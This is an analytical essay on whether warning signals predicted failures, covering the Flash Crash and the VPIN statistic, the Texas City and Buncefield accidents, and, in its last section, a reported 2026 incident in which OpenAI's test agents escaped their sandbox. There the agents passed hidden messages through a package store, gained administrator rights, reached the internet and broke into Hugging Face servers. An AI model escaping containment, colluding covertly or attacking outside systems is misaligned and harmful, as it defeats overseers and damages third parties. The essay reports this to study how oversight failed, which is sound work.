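On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The automated order at the centre of the crash worked as programmed, so there was no error message, whereas Knight Capital and Citigroup had alerts about faults in their own systems. Three researchers claimed that a statistic computed from ordinary trading records had given hours of warning. This is the best-known claim that an anomaly measure predicted a failure of automated markets.

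### The crash

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

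That rule was dangerous because volume can rise without new buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly, first bought from the program, then traded contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All this trading raised the amount the program could sell.

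Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three previous days, so anyone watching them for unusual behaviour would probably have missed the danger. The difference was the size of the order, which was 75,000 contracts. The combined holdings of the fast firms and similar intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts in those four days.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (Wu, Bethel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the E-mini lost more than 6% at its worst but ended the session only 0.5% below its 2:32 price. Some individual shares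 moved much further, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

### How VPIN works

The statistic is VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. Its inventors, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, focused on market makers, who lose money when they trade with better-informed people. Heavy one-sided trading suggests that this is happening. Market makers may then withdraw, and without them even a modest order can move the price a long way.

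VPIN estimates how one-sided trading has been, in three steps:

1. Cut the trading record into "buckets" of equal volume. For the E-mini, a bucket usually holds 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's trading.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket's volume came from buyers accepting a seller's price, and how much from sellers accepting a buyer's price.
3. Take the difference between the two, ignore its sign and divide by the bucket's volume. Then average the result over the latest buckets, usually 50.

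For n buckets of volume V, the formula is:

VPIN = (1/n) × Σ |buys − sells| / V

Here is an example with three buckets of 1,000 contracts:

| Bucket | Buys | Sells | Absolute imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Average (VPIN) | | | 0.40 |

If the third bucket had contained 100 buys and 900 sells, VPIN would still be 0.40, although the market would have switched from buying to heavy selling.

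### The claim of two hours' warning

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) reported in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that VPIN had detected increasingly dangerous order flow in the hours and days before the collapse. By their timeline, VPIN was in the top 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. They wrote that it reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. López de Prado told Bloomberg that the measure could have signaled the danger "two hours in advance".

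*Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* also states that VPIN's inventors had applied for a patent on it and had a financial interest in it. This makes independent checks of the claim more important, though it doesn't make the claim false.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) rebuilt the measure from E-mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They confirmed that VPIN rose from below 0.40 in early trading on the day of the crash to about 0.53 just before it began. But VPIN had exceeded 0.53 on 26 earlier days, about once a month, and it reached its record high only after the crash was over.

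The result depends slightly on where the first bucket starts, since that sets the boundaries of all the others. Andersen and Bondarenko therefore computed 400 versions for the day of the crash, moving the start by 100 contracts each time. Just before the crash, the versions ranged from 0.52 to 0.56. None was at a historical high, so none supported the claim of a record.

### Why VPIN peaked late

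The main problem is in the second step, estimating buys and sells. The original VPIN grouped trades into one-minute bars and counted all of a bar's volume as buying if the price rose over that minute, or as selling if it fell. On a quiet day a bucket contains many minutes, so buying and selling minutes partly cancel out. When trading is frantic, a whole bucket can fill within one minute, and VPIN then counts every contract in it as on the same side.

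Andersen and Bondarenko calculated the average imbalance in a bucket if a coin toss decided each minute's direction and every minute had equal volume. It would be 0.25 with ten minutes to a bucket, 0.38 with four, 0.5 with two, and 1 with one. Faster trading alone can therefore quadruple VPIN. Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, buckets were filling in less than a minute, so VPIN had to rise steeply regardless of the true balance of buying and selling.

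Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, introduced a different method, bulk volume classification, which divides each bar's volume between buying and selling according to how far the price moved. If the price didn't change, half the volume counts as buying. A rise of one standard deviation makes it 84%, and a rise of two makes it 98%. This avoids assigning a whole bar to one side, but large price moves then produce a high VPIN. Volatile periods tend to persist, so a statistic built from recent price moves will predict further moves even if it contains no information about who is buying.

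Andersen and Bondarenko tested how well several measures predicted the average size of price moves over the next 50 buckets, about a day's trading:

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Original VPIN | 8% |
| VPIN with coin-toss directions | 27% |
| VPIN with bulk classification | 39% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 34% |
| VIX, a volatility index based on option prices | 78% |

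The coin-toss version contains no information about buying or selling, yet it predicted price moves better than the original, so estimating the direction of trades had made the forecast worse. VPIN might still be useful, but only in rare, extreme conditions. Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge that this possibility is hard to test with a short sample, and a single crash can't establish it.

*Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) used the exchange's records of price quotes to identify whether the buyer or the seller had initiated each trade, for more than 99.95% of trades. With this classification, a higher VPIN was associated with lower future volatility. This is the most damaging result for VPIN, because if one-sided trading warns of trouble, measuring it more accurately should improve the warning.

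### The inventors' reply

In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) wrote that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. The first complaint is unfair because Andersen and Bondarenko tested bulk classification as well as the original version. Bulk classification made the reading before the crash look more ordinary, with higher values on 49 earlier days, compared with 26 under the original version.

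The rejoinder also dismissed isolated high readings in the past, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), the critics calculated that the original version had stayed above only about its 95th percentile during that hour, as it had for at least an hour on 39 earlier days. The bulk version had stayed above only its 79th percentile.

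Percentiles can also make a reading sound rarer than it is. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so a value in the top 1% can occur on more than 1% of days. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, the bulk version reached its 99th percentile on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year, and its 90th percentile on about one day in six.

The two sides also disagree about which classification is more accurate. Easley and colleagues argue that fast trading makes trade-by-trade classification unreliable. Andersen and Bondarenko found that comparing each trade's price with the previous one misclassified 2.3% of E-mini volume, while bulk classification with one-minute bars misclassified 8.3%. The bulk method's errors also grew when markets were volatile, which is when an exchange would most need the measure.

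### Sixteen thousand ways to compute it

The largest test in VPIN's favour came from Wu and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They used about 3 billion trades in 94 futures contracts, including ones on share indices, metals and currencies, from January 2007 to July 2012. They tried 16,000 combinations of VPIN's adjustable settings, such as the size of a bucket and the threshold for an alarm.

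An alarm counted as false if the largest price swing within a set time after it was no larger than the average for 10,000 randomly chosen periods. The best combination had a false alarm rate of 7%, averaged over the 94 contracts. The median rate for all combinations was about 20%, and 70 combinations exceeded 50%.

Wu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same data on which they reported the 7%, so that figure is probably somewhat too low. They acknowledged that those settings might not suit other data. A stricter test would choose the settings on the first few years and count false alarms in the rest. But the choice of settings mattered less than the alarm threshold. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, average settings gave around 12% false alarms, while at the 90th percentile even the best settings gave 27%.

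The bigger weakness is that an alarm counted as correct whenever the swing was larger than average. If four in ten random periods would pass that test, 7% false alarms implies a likelihood ratio of about 20. That is impressive for predicting larger-than-average swings, but most such swings aren't crashes. On the E-mini, the alarms fell on 28 days in five and a half years, and 20 of those days were in October and November 2008, when markets were already in obvious trouble. The list includes 6 May 2010 but doesn't give the time of the alarm, so we can't tell whether the warning came before the crash.

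Andersen and Bondarenko argued that the S&P 500's recent volatility, a simpler measure, would have done better. When it was above its 90th percentile, later volatility was below average only 1.2% of the time, and when it was above its 95th, later volatility was never below average. Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014), in *Testing VPIN on Big Data*, objected that the zero rates came from cases with no alarms. That can't be right, because 5% of readings lie above the 95th percentile by definition. Their better defence is that they averaged their 7% over 94 very different contracts, while Andersen and Bondarenko used one index.

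Wu and colleagues also reported that, in earlier work, VPIN had given strong signals for a number of individual stocks more than an hour before the crash. Judging that result would require knowing how many stocks gave no signal and how often the same stocks gave one on ordinary days.

### Using VPIN to halt trading

Regulators were considering VPIN as a trigger for trading halts, according to Imperial College London's summary of a talk on VPIN. *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2017) tested the idea on 45 Spanish stocks over 12 years. The Spanish exchange had halted trading in these stocks 6,740 times after sharp price moves. Depending on the settings, only 4.5% to 9.9% of the halts fell in periods that VPIN had flagged as dangerous.

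Whether that is better than chance depends on how much trading the flagged periods covered. A period began when VPIN reached its 99th percentile and ended when it fell below its 85th, so flagged periods could have covered from about 1% to 15% of readings. Halts would have been several times as common as usual in flagged periods if those periods covered about 1% of readings, but less common than usual if they covered about 15%. Either way, VPIN missed at least nine in ten halts.

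VPIN also gave false alarms. After it crossed the threshold, the gap between buying and selling prices was rarely unusual, and the volume of waiting orders didn't change significantly. In flagged periods without a trading halt, prices moved much less than the minimum needed to trigger one. Abad and colleagues conclude that VPIN could at most supplement price limits.

The exchange would also have had trouble using such an early warning on 6 May 2010. Easley and colleagues had once illustrated VPIN's use with a rule that temporarily halts trading when VPIN passes its 90th percentile. By their timeline, VPIN did so at 11:55 a.m., more than two and a half hours before the fund began selling. A five-minute halt would have ended long before the selling started, and a halt lasting until mid-afternoon would have closed a working market because of a reading that occurs on many ordinary days.

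A milder response could have made better use of the lead time. In *Federal Market Information Technology in the Post-Flash Crash Era*, Bethel, Leinweber and colleagues propose slowing trading instead of stopping it, like a yellow traffic light. An exchange could also have required large automated orders to include a minimum price for the rest of the day. That would have addressed the flaw in the fund's program, and it would disrupt trading so little that many false alarms would be tolerable.

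But the exchange wouldn't have needed VPIN for this. By 2:00 p.m. the VIX, divided by its average over the previous month, was close to its 99th percentile, while the bulk version of VPIN was at about its 80th. The VIX reading would need the same check for false alarms. An exchange could also simply have required minimum prices every day.

Traders who would gain from a halt might also learn to manipulate a VPIN trigger to cause one. In the original version, a single small trade at the end of a minute can change the direction assigned to the whole minute's volume.

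### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move, or are about to move, beyond a set limit. The CME's version checks for stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level and can trigger one another. It paused the E-mini for five seconds when such orders would have pushed the price beyond a range of 6 index points, or about half a percent. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause but not trade. An auction then set a new starting price.

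López de Prado objected that circuit breakers act "after the infection is already widespread". He was right about the E-mini, which had already suffered most of its fall when the pause began. But a circuit breaker responds to damage rather than predicting it, like the position limit that Knight Capital's router lacked, so it can work against causes that nobody has anticipated. Its false alarms can also do very little harm. A hundred unnecessary five-second pauses in a year would halt trading for less than nine minutes in total.

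The pause is a plausible explanation for the end of the crash, because almost no buy orders were left and the pause gave buyers time to place more. One recovery doesn't prove this, though, since buyers might have returned anyway.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares continued to fall after 2:45, as falling prices triggered more stop orders and few buyers remained. In June 2010, American exchanges and the SEC introduced brief halts for individual securities whose prices move rapidly. Spain's exchange had used a similar system since 2001, which based its limits on each stock's recent volatility and restarted trading with an auction of about five minutes.

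## Texas City and Buncefield

In 2005, a tower at the Texas City refinery in the United States and a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed during filling, after the instruments that should have shown their levels failed. These plants were only partly automated. Computers displayed levels and sounded alarms, and some valves could close automatically, but operators ran the filling. The accidents are still useful for studying warnings because investigators could reconstruct how the protective equipment had behaved for months or years beforehand.

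### The tower that seemed to be emptying

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report two years later.

Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, including a 170-foot tower that separates light liquids from heavy ones by heating them. They pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, until it spilled into a pipe at the top. Relief valves then opened and sent it to a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects emergency releases. The drum's stack was open to the air and had no flare to burn off releases. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, which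 BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

The tower's level gauge covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom.

| Time | Level shown (feet) | True level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the night shift's filling | 9.0 | 13 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The gauge measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Once the liquid covered the weight, adding more did not change the reading. Heating the liquid lowered the reading, because hot liquid is less dense and supports the weight less, so the reading fell while the tower filled. Nobody had updated the gauge's data sheet since 1975, when the tower held a different liquid. The operator at the control panel expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right to him.

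The tower had two high-level alarms, neither of which could stop the pumps. One went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point and expected the alarm. The other, a switch set slightly higher, never sounded. Staff had reported it as faulty several times in two years, and the maintenance system showed some of the repairs as closed although technicians had not completed them. On the day of the explosion, its silence seemed to confirm that the level was falling.

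Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have exposed the problem without either alarm. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The 4,100 was wrong, but even by the displayed figures the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The two flows appeared on separate screens, and the start-up procedure included no step for comparing them.

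### Eight earlier releases

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found eight serious incidents involving the same blowdown drum in the 11 years before the explosion. Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999.

| Date | What happened | What the company did about it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | Another tower overfilled; vapour cloud | Safety investigation; some actions never completed |
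| 17 February 1994 | Leaking relief valves; vapour release | Covered by the same investigation |
| 27 February 1994 | Relief valves opened five or six times; large vapour cloud | Logged one short discharge as an environmental event |
| 8 May 1995 | Vent left open for over 20 hours during a start-up | Environmental investigation; blamed operator error |
| 4 October 1998 | Stack caught fire in a storm | No investigation or database entry |
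| 16 January 1999 | Liquid drained into the drum reached the sewer; vapour cloud | No report |
| 23 July 2000 | Stack fire lasting five 12-hour shifts | No investigation or database entry |
| 25 March 2004 | Relief valves opened after a power loss; vapour cloud | Logged as an environmental event |

These releases were full precursors because the open stack was part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. They started in different ways, so the cause of the next one was hard to predict, but it was clear that a flare would make it less dangerous, as it would have in nearly every earlier case. In 1992, federal inspectors cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting this drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

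The closest match to the 2005 Texas City explosion was an incident in a neighbouring unit in 2004. Relief valves sent liquid into a blowdown drum, the drum's high-level switch failed, and liquid spewed from the top of the stack to the ground. BP's investigators blamed operator error and the switch. They didn't ask whether the drum was too small or whether the stack should have been open to the air.

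### Eighteen start-ups without an explosion

The refinery's computers had also kept data on 19 start-ups of the tower since April 2000, including the one that ended in the accident. In 15, the level rose above the gauge's range, where operators could not readily tell how much liquid was in the tower. In eight, it stayed there for more than an hour. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one start-up.

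Here, unusually, the records of uneventful days survive, so we can fill in the "No accident" column of the four-cell table. If the accident is one of the 15, the level also exceeded the range in 14 of the 18 start-ups that ended safely, or 78%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is almost useless for predicting which start-up would end in an explosion. The ratio for staying out of range for more than an hour is about 2.6. These figures are rough because they rest on a single accident.

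The data were much better evidence of how risky the unit was in general than of whether it would fail on a particular morning. They showed that operators usually started it without a working measure of the level, which was reason enough to repair the gauge and add an automatic cut-off. The 18 safe start-ups were little reassurance because, by the rule of three, they were compatible with a risk of disaster as high as one in six per start-up.

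### Injury rates and explosions

BP judged safety at Texas City largely by the recordable injury rate. BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. The rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, which gave safety a weight of 10% and cost a weight of 50%. In July 2004 the site's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that the rate was their best ever.

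Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died in 2004. By August of that year, Texas City accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents (fires, explosions and chemical releases). A BP vice-president said that executives had considered intervening further but held back because the injury rate had improved.

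A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of an explosion rises. Suppose its staff work 4 million hours a year and have 20 recordable injuries, a rate of 1 per 200,000 hours. A campaign for gloves and handrails halves that rate, while neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In 99 years out of 100 nothing explodes, so the managers see a rate of 0.5 and receive their bonuses. Near misses in American mines gave some warning of deaths, but minor injuries such as sprained ankles give no information about the condition of a refinery's relief valves.

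The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. According to Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal, the panel concluded that BP had mistakenly treated improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) said the result was a false sense of confidence.

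The panel found serious process safety problems at all five BP refineries, but only Texas City had just suffered a disaster on this scale. BP couldn't have predicted which refinery would be next from those problems alone. Losses from process accidents pointed more clearly to Texas City, which accounted for 45% of BP's refining total over five years, although some of that share may reflect the refinery's size.

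In 2004, three senior BP engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, published the lessons of earlier accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They warned that counts of days away from work were a poor guide to major hazards, and recommended separate indicators for those hazards.

Eight days before the explosion, staff at Texas City warned in the site's business plan of 15 March 2005 that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. In the previous 30 years, 23 workers had died there, or about one every 16 months, so the forecast roughly matched the base rate. A survey finished in January was more informative because the consultants who ran it could compare the site with others, and they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. The survey was a good reason to inspect the whole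 site, though it didn't identify the tower as the danger.

### The gauge and the padlock at Buncefield

Nine months later, on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead. The vapour exploded just after 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. Nobody died. The industrial estate next door was quiet because it was early on a Sunday, and the explosion might otherwise have done far more harm. The Competent Authority, which regulates major hazards, gives the official account of the causes in *Buncefield*.

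The gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3:05 a.m., and petrol began to spill at 5:37. The tank had three alarms for successively higher levels, but all three depended on that gauge's reading, so none of them sounded. Staff relied on these alarms to control filling, and their only screen could fully show just one tank at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others.

The gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since the tank returned to service after maintenance on 31 August. Sometimes the control room supervisors freed it by "stowing", or raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. Other times they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems.

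According to Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, reports from the contractor's visits mentioned stiff gears, which the engineer adjusted, and bearings that needed changing, which nobody changed. The gauge was working each time the engineer left, so the problem appeared to be solved. The fault then recurred several times, and each recurrence was evidence that nobody had found the cause.

When the gauge stuck, an independent switch near the top of the tank should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Its test lever had to be horizontal in normal use. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. The lowered position was meant for tanks where the switch detected low levels, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal.

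The manufacturer hadn't explained the padlock's purpose, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought it was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it in July 2004. After each test, the lever was either in the disabled position or free to drop into it. A tester could therefore hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the tank unprotected. A better procedure would also have checked the lever's position after the test. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

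An invented example shows how much the two faults mattered together. Suppose a gauge sticks 50 times a year, and one of those times nobody notices before the tank is full. The tank would overflow about once a century if the switch works 99 times in 100, but once a year if the switch is disabled. Staff at the depot could see the gauge sticking, which looked like a nuisance, but they could not see that the switch was disabled, so they could not have known from the gauge alone how dangerous the combination was.

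Anyone who knew the gauge was sticking had reason to act, even without knowing about the padlock, because a stuck gauge is itself a failure of protection. The official account doesn't report how often gauges stuck at other tanks or depots, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, but repairing a gauge doesn't require predicting an accident. Later versions of the gauging system could also sound an alarm when a tank's level stayed still while fuel was flowing in. The same kind of cross-check would have exposed the false reading at Texas City.

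### Did people get used to the faults or never hear of them?

The usual explanation for cases like these is normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a fault as normal because it has repeatedly caused no harm. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. A simpler explanation is that nobody recorded the faults or passed them on, so the people who could have acted didn't know about them. We can roughly distinguish the two by whether those people knew about the faults, since they couldn't have got used to faults they hadn't heard of.

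The simpler explanation is enough for Buncefield's managers, because the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. The depot had an electronic defect log, but the supervisors didn't use it consistently. Their shifts overlapped only briefly, they weren't paid for the overlap, and the handover form had no place to record events during the shift. The supervisors may not have seen a pattern either. There were eight of them, so if one or two were on duty at a time, each would have seen the gauge fail perhaps two to four times in over three months.

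Some of them were also less complacent than the theory implies. One asked for a back-up switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable, and staff brought an alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full. The theory better fits the contractor, Motherwell, whose staff knew how often the depot called them out but, according to the Competent Authority, never asked why. It also fits the depot's tolerance for broken or missing switches. The depot kept using Tank 912 for about three months in 2004 with a switch that people knew was broken, and ran a busy neighbouring tank without one for at least nine months.

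The operators at Texas City had clearly got used to high liquid levels. The panel operator considered a reading of 97% normal and couldn't recall a start-up with the level as low as the 50% in the written procedure. He and his colleagues also kept the level high deliberately, because the furnace could shut down or be damaged if it dropped too far. They knew the danger of a low level but not of a high one, which is a slightly different failure from growing careless about a known risk.

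Managers at the Texas City refinery said they didn't know about the deviations, although the computer had recorded every one. Turnover may have made this worse, since the refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the accident. Neither explanation accounts for the supervisors' decisions on the last day before the start-up, which came from schedule pressure. They knew that the gauge needed repair but put it off for lack of time, and one of them stopped technicians who were checking the alarms.

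An automatic count helps when nobody records a fault, but people who already know about a fault and tolerate it can ignore the count too, so a stop rule is needed to make them act. If Buncefield had taken a tank out of service after its gauge stuck three times in a month, the rule would have applied by late September, given the average rate at which the gauge stuck. That was more than two months before the explosion. The rule would have been unpopular because the depot was already short of tank space.

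### Indicators in four tiers

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union develop common indicators of process safety. The institute published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754) and has revised them since. The indicators form a pyramid of four tiers, with the rarest and worst events at the top.

| Tier | What it counts | Nearest example from Texas City |
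|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, or above a set quantity | The explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences or smaller quantities | Some of the earlier vapour releases, depending on their size |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as exceeding a safe operating limit | Start-ups with excessive pressure |
| 4 | How well the site maintains its safeguards, such as overdue repairs | Unfinished actions from investigations |

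Companies use common definitions for Tiers 1 and 2, which allows public comparison between companies. They choose their own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, mainly for internal use.

The scheme is a clear improvement on counting sprains, because all four tiers concern the relevant hazard. But a Tier 3 measure can only track dangers that someone has already recognised, so the scheme wouldn't automatically have caught the problem at Texas City. BP had never set a safe operating limit for a high level in the tower, so a count of exceeded limits would have left out the most important deviation.

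Tier 1 and 2 rates also use hours worked as the measure of exposure, which is more suitable for falls than for explosions. If a refinery doubles its hours by bringing in contractors for maintenance, the same number of releases gives half the rate, even though the equipment hasn't changed. Amoco had calculated from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation, so releases per start-up would be a useful additional measure.

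Tier 4 measures are the easiest to improve on paper. Texas City's managers tracked the share of process safety actions that staff completed on time. It fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager said it had fallen since the refinery removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. The percentages alone don't show whether the bonus had led staff to complete more actions on time or only to mark more of them complete. Maintenance staff at the site could close a job without finishing it.

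There is little public evidence that the lower tiers predict serious releases. The rise in leaks at Texas City before the explosion suggests that they might, but it comes from one site with one disaster. The Competent Authority believes that a few simple indicators would have alerted Buncefield's management. This is plausible, but the Authority made that judgment after the accident and without figures from depots that had no accident. The wider research on leading indicators is mostly too weak to settle the question.

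A proper test would need data from many companies. Suppose sites with poor Tier 3 scores have twice as many Tier 1 events as sites with good ones, and the two groups are equally large. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 70 Tier 1 events. If a typical site has one every five years, the test would need about 350 site-years of data, or 35 sites for ten years. The industry could collect this if companies agreed on what to count in Tier 3 and shared the results.

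Meanwhile, accidents have continued. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City accident, connects that accident with a fatal release and fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. Determining whether the indicators gave any warning at Toledo would require comparing its lower-tier figures from the years before the fire with those of refineries that had no fire.

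## Warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over three days they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. As at the Texas City refinery, computers had been recording signs of trouble for weeks, and some staff had seen them.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is the main account of the incident. The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation using ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, also took part, with fewer safeguards than customers'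 versions have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's public products do such things. OpenAI later found that running the test with ChatGPT's normal set-up can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with the evaluator METR, reported that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven.

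### Signals and lead times

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so the lead times below run to that date.

| First available | Signal | Who saw it at the time | Lead time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | Training that rewarded breaking out of tasks | Nobody known | Up to about two months | None |
| 11 May | Flood of packages on RubyGems, a software site | RubyGems and security firms | 61 days | RubyGems closed sign-ups |
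| 12 May | An agent's note asking other agents for a file | Nobody known | 60 days | None |
| 13 May | Agents using strangers' Hugging Face credentials | Nobody known | 59 days | None |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An OpenAI team | About 46 days | None reported |
| 27 June | Security alert | On-call staff | 14 days | Evaluation continued |
| 4 July | Outage | OpenAI staff | 7 days | Investigation |
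| 5 July | Security alert | Incident responders | 6 days | Repairs; evaluations resumed on 7 July |

### What one team saw in May

By 26 May, agents in a supposedly closed environment had reached the internet. They had been leaving one another messages in an in-house store of software packages, and some of the messages helped other agents get out. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the store for messages and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

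In July the agents worked together, left the test environment and broke into another company's computers, none of which OpenAI had intended. The team in May had already seen the first two, so it knew that the barrier around the agents wasn't working. Like the sticking gauge at Buncefield, that was reason enough to act, even though the team couldn't have known what the target would be.

OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team, and it doesn't mention a response or a rule that required one. One team knew in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI knew. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board.

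### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for computers that will accept connections, inside OpenAI's research network. Two weeks before the break-in, staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the package store. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

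That decision was partly defensible, because scanning is ordinary behaviour in a test of hacking ability and the alert alone was probably weak evidence of a real problem. Staff who halted every hacking test that set off a security alarm would finish very few. But these staff had investigated further and found agents cooperating through a channel that nobody had given them, which the nature of the test doesn't explain.

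Stopping to investigate would probably have been cheap, too. Suppose a day's pause cost $100,000. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His demand doesn't measure the damage, but if the harm was anywhere near that figure, a pause that prevented the break-in would have paid for itself even if the chance of a break-in was only 1 in 1,000.

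The pause would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate further. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package store on 26 June, the day before the alert, but staff didn't discover this until 5 July.

OpenAI's report gives no criterion for the on-call decision. The company has since begun to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests that both had been unclear.

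### An outage and a repair

The agents used the package store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An outage is a vague signal, since a full disk can cause one. But the investigation of this outage showed that agents had compromised the store, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation of the much clearer alert in June had not shown this. Perhaps staff looked harder this time because a broken service disrupts people's work, which the messages between agents had not done.

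An alert followed on 5 July. Responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. They had a rebuilt store online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The staff who investigated in June knew about the messages but apparently not about the administrator rights. In July the responders found the administrator rights, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board. Anyone with both facts could have worked out that agents were teaching one another how to break in, and that closing the known routes was unlikely to be enough.

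The repair stopped three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store, but the attempts showed that agents were still trying to get out. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the evaluations resumed, and had a new message board that afternoon.

The problem recurred after a fix on 8 July, three days before the break-in. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed. A simple rule would have been to stop any run without permitted internet access as soon as one of its agents got online. False alarms would have been rare, because any connection in such a run is a violation. The rule would have applied in late May, when a team saw the violations, but on 8 July it would also have needed a working detector.

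### Nine days to find the culprit

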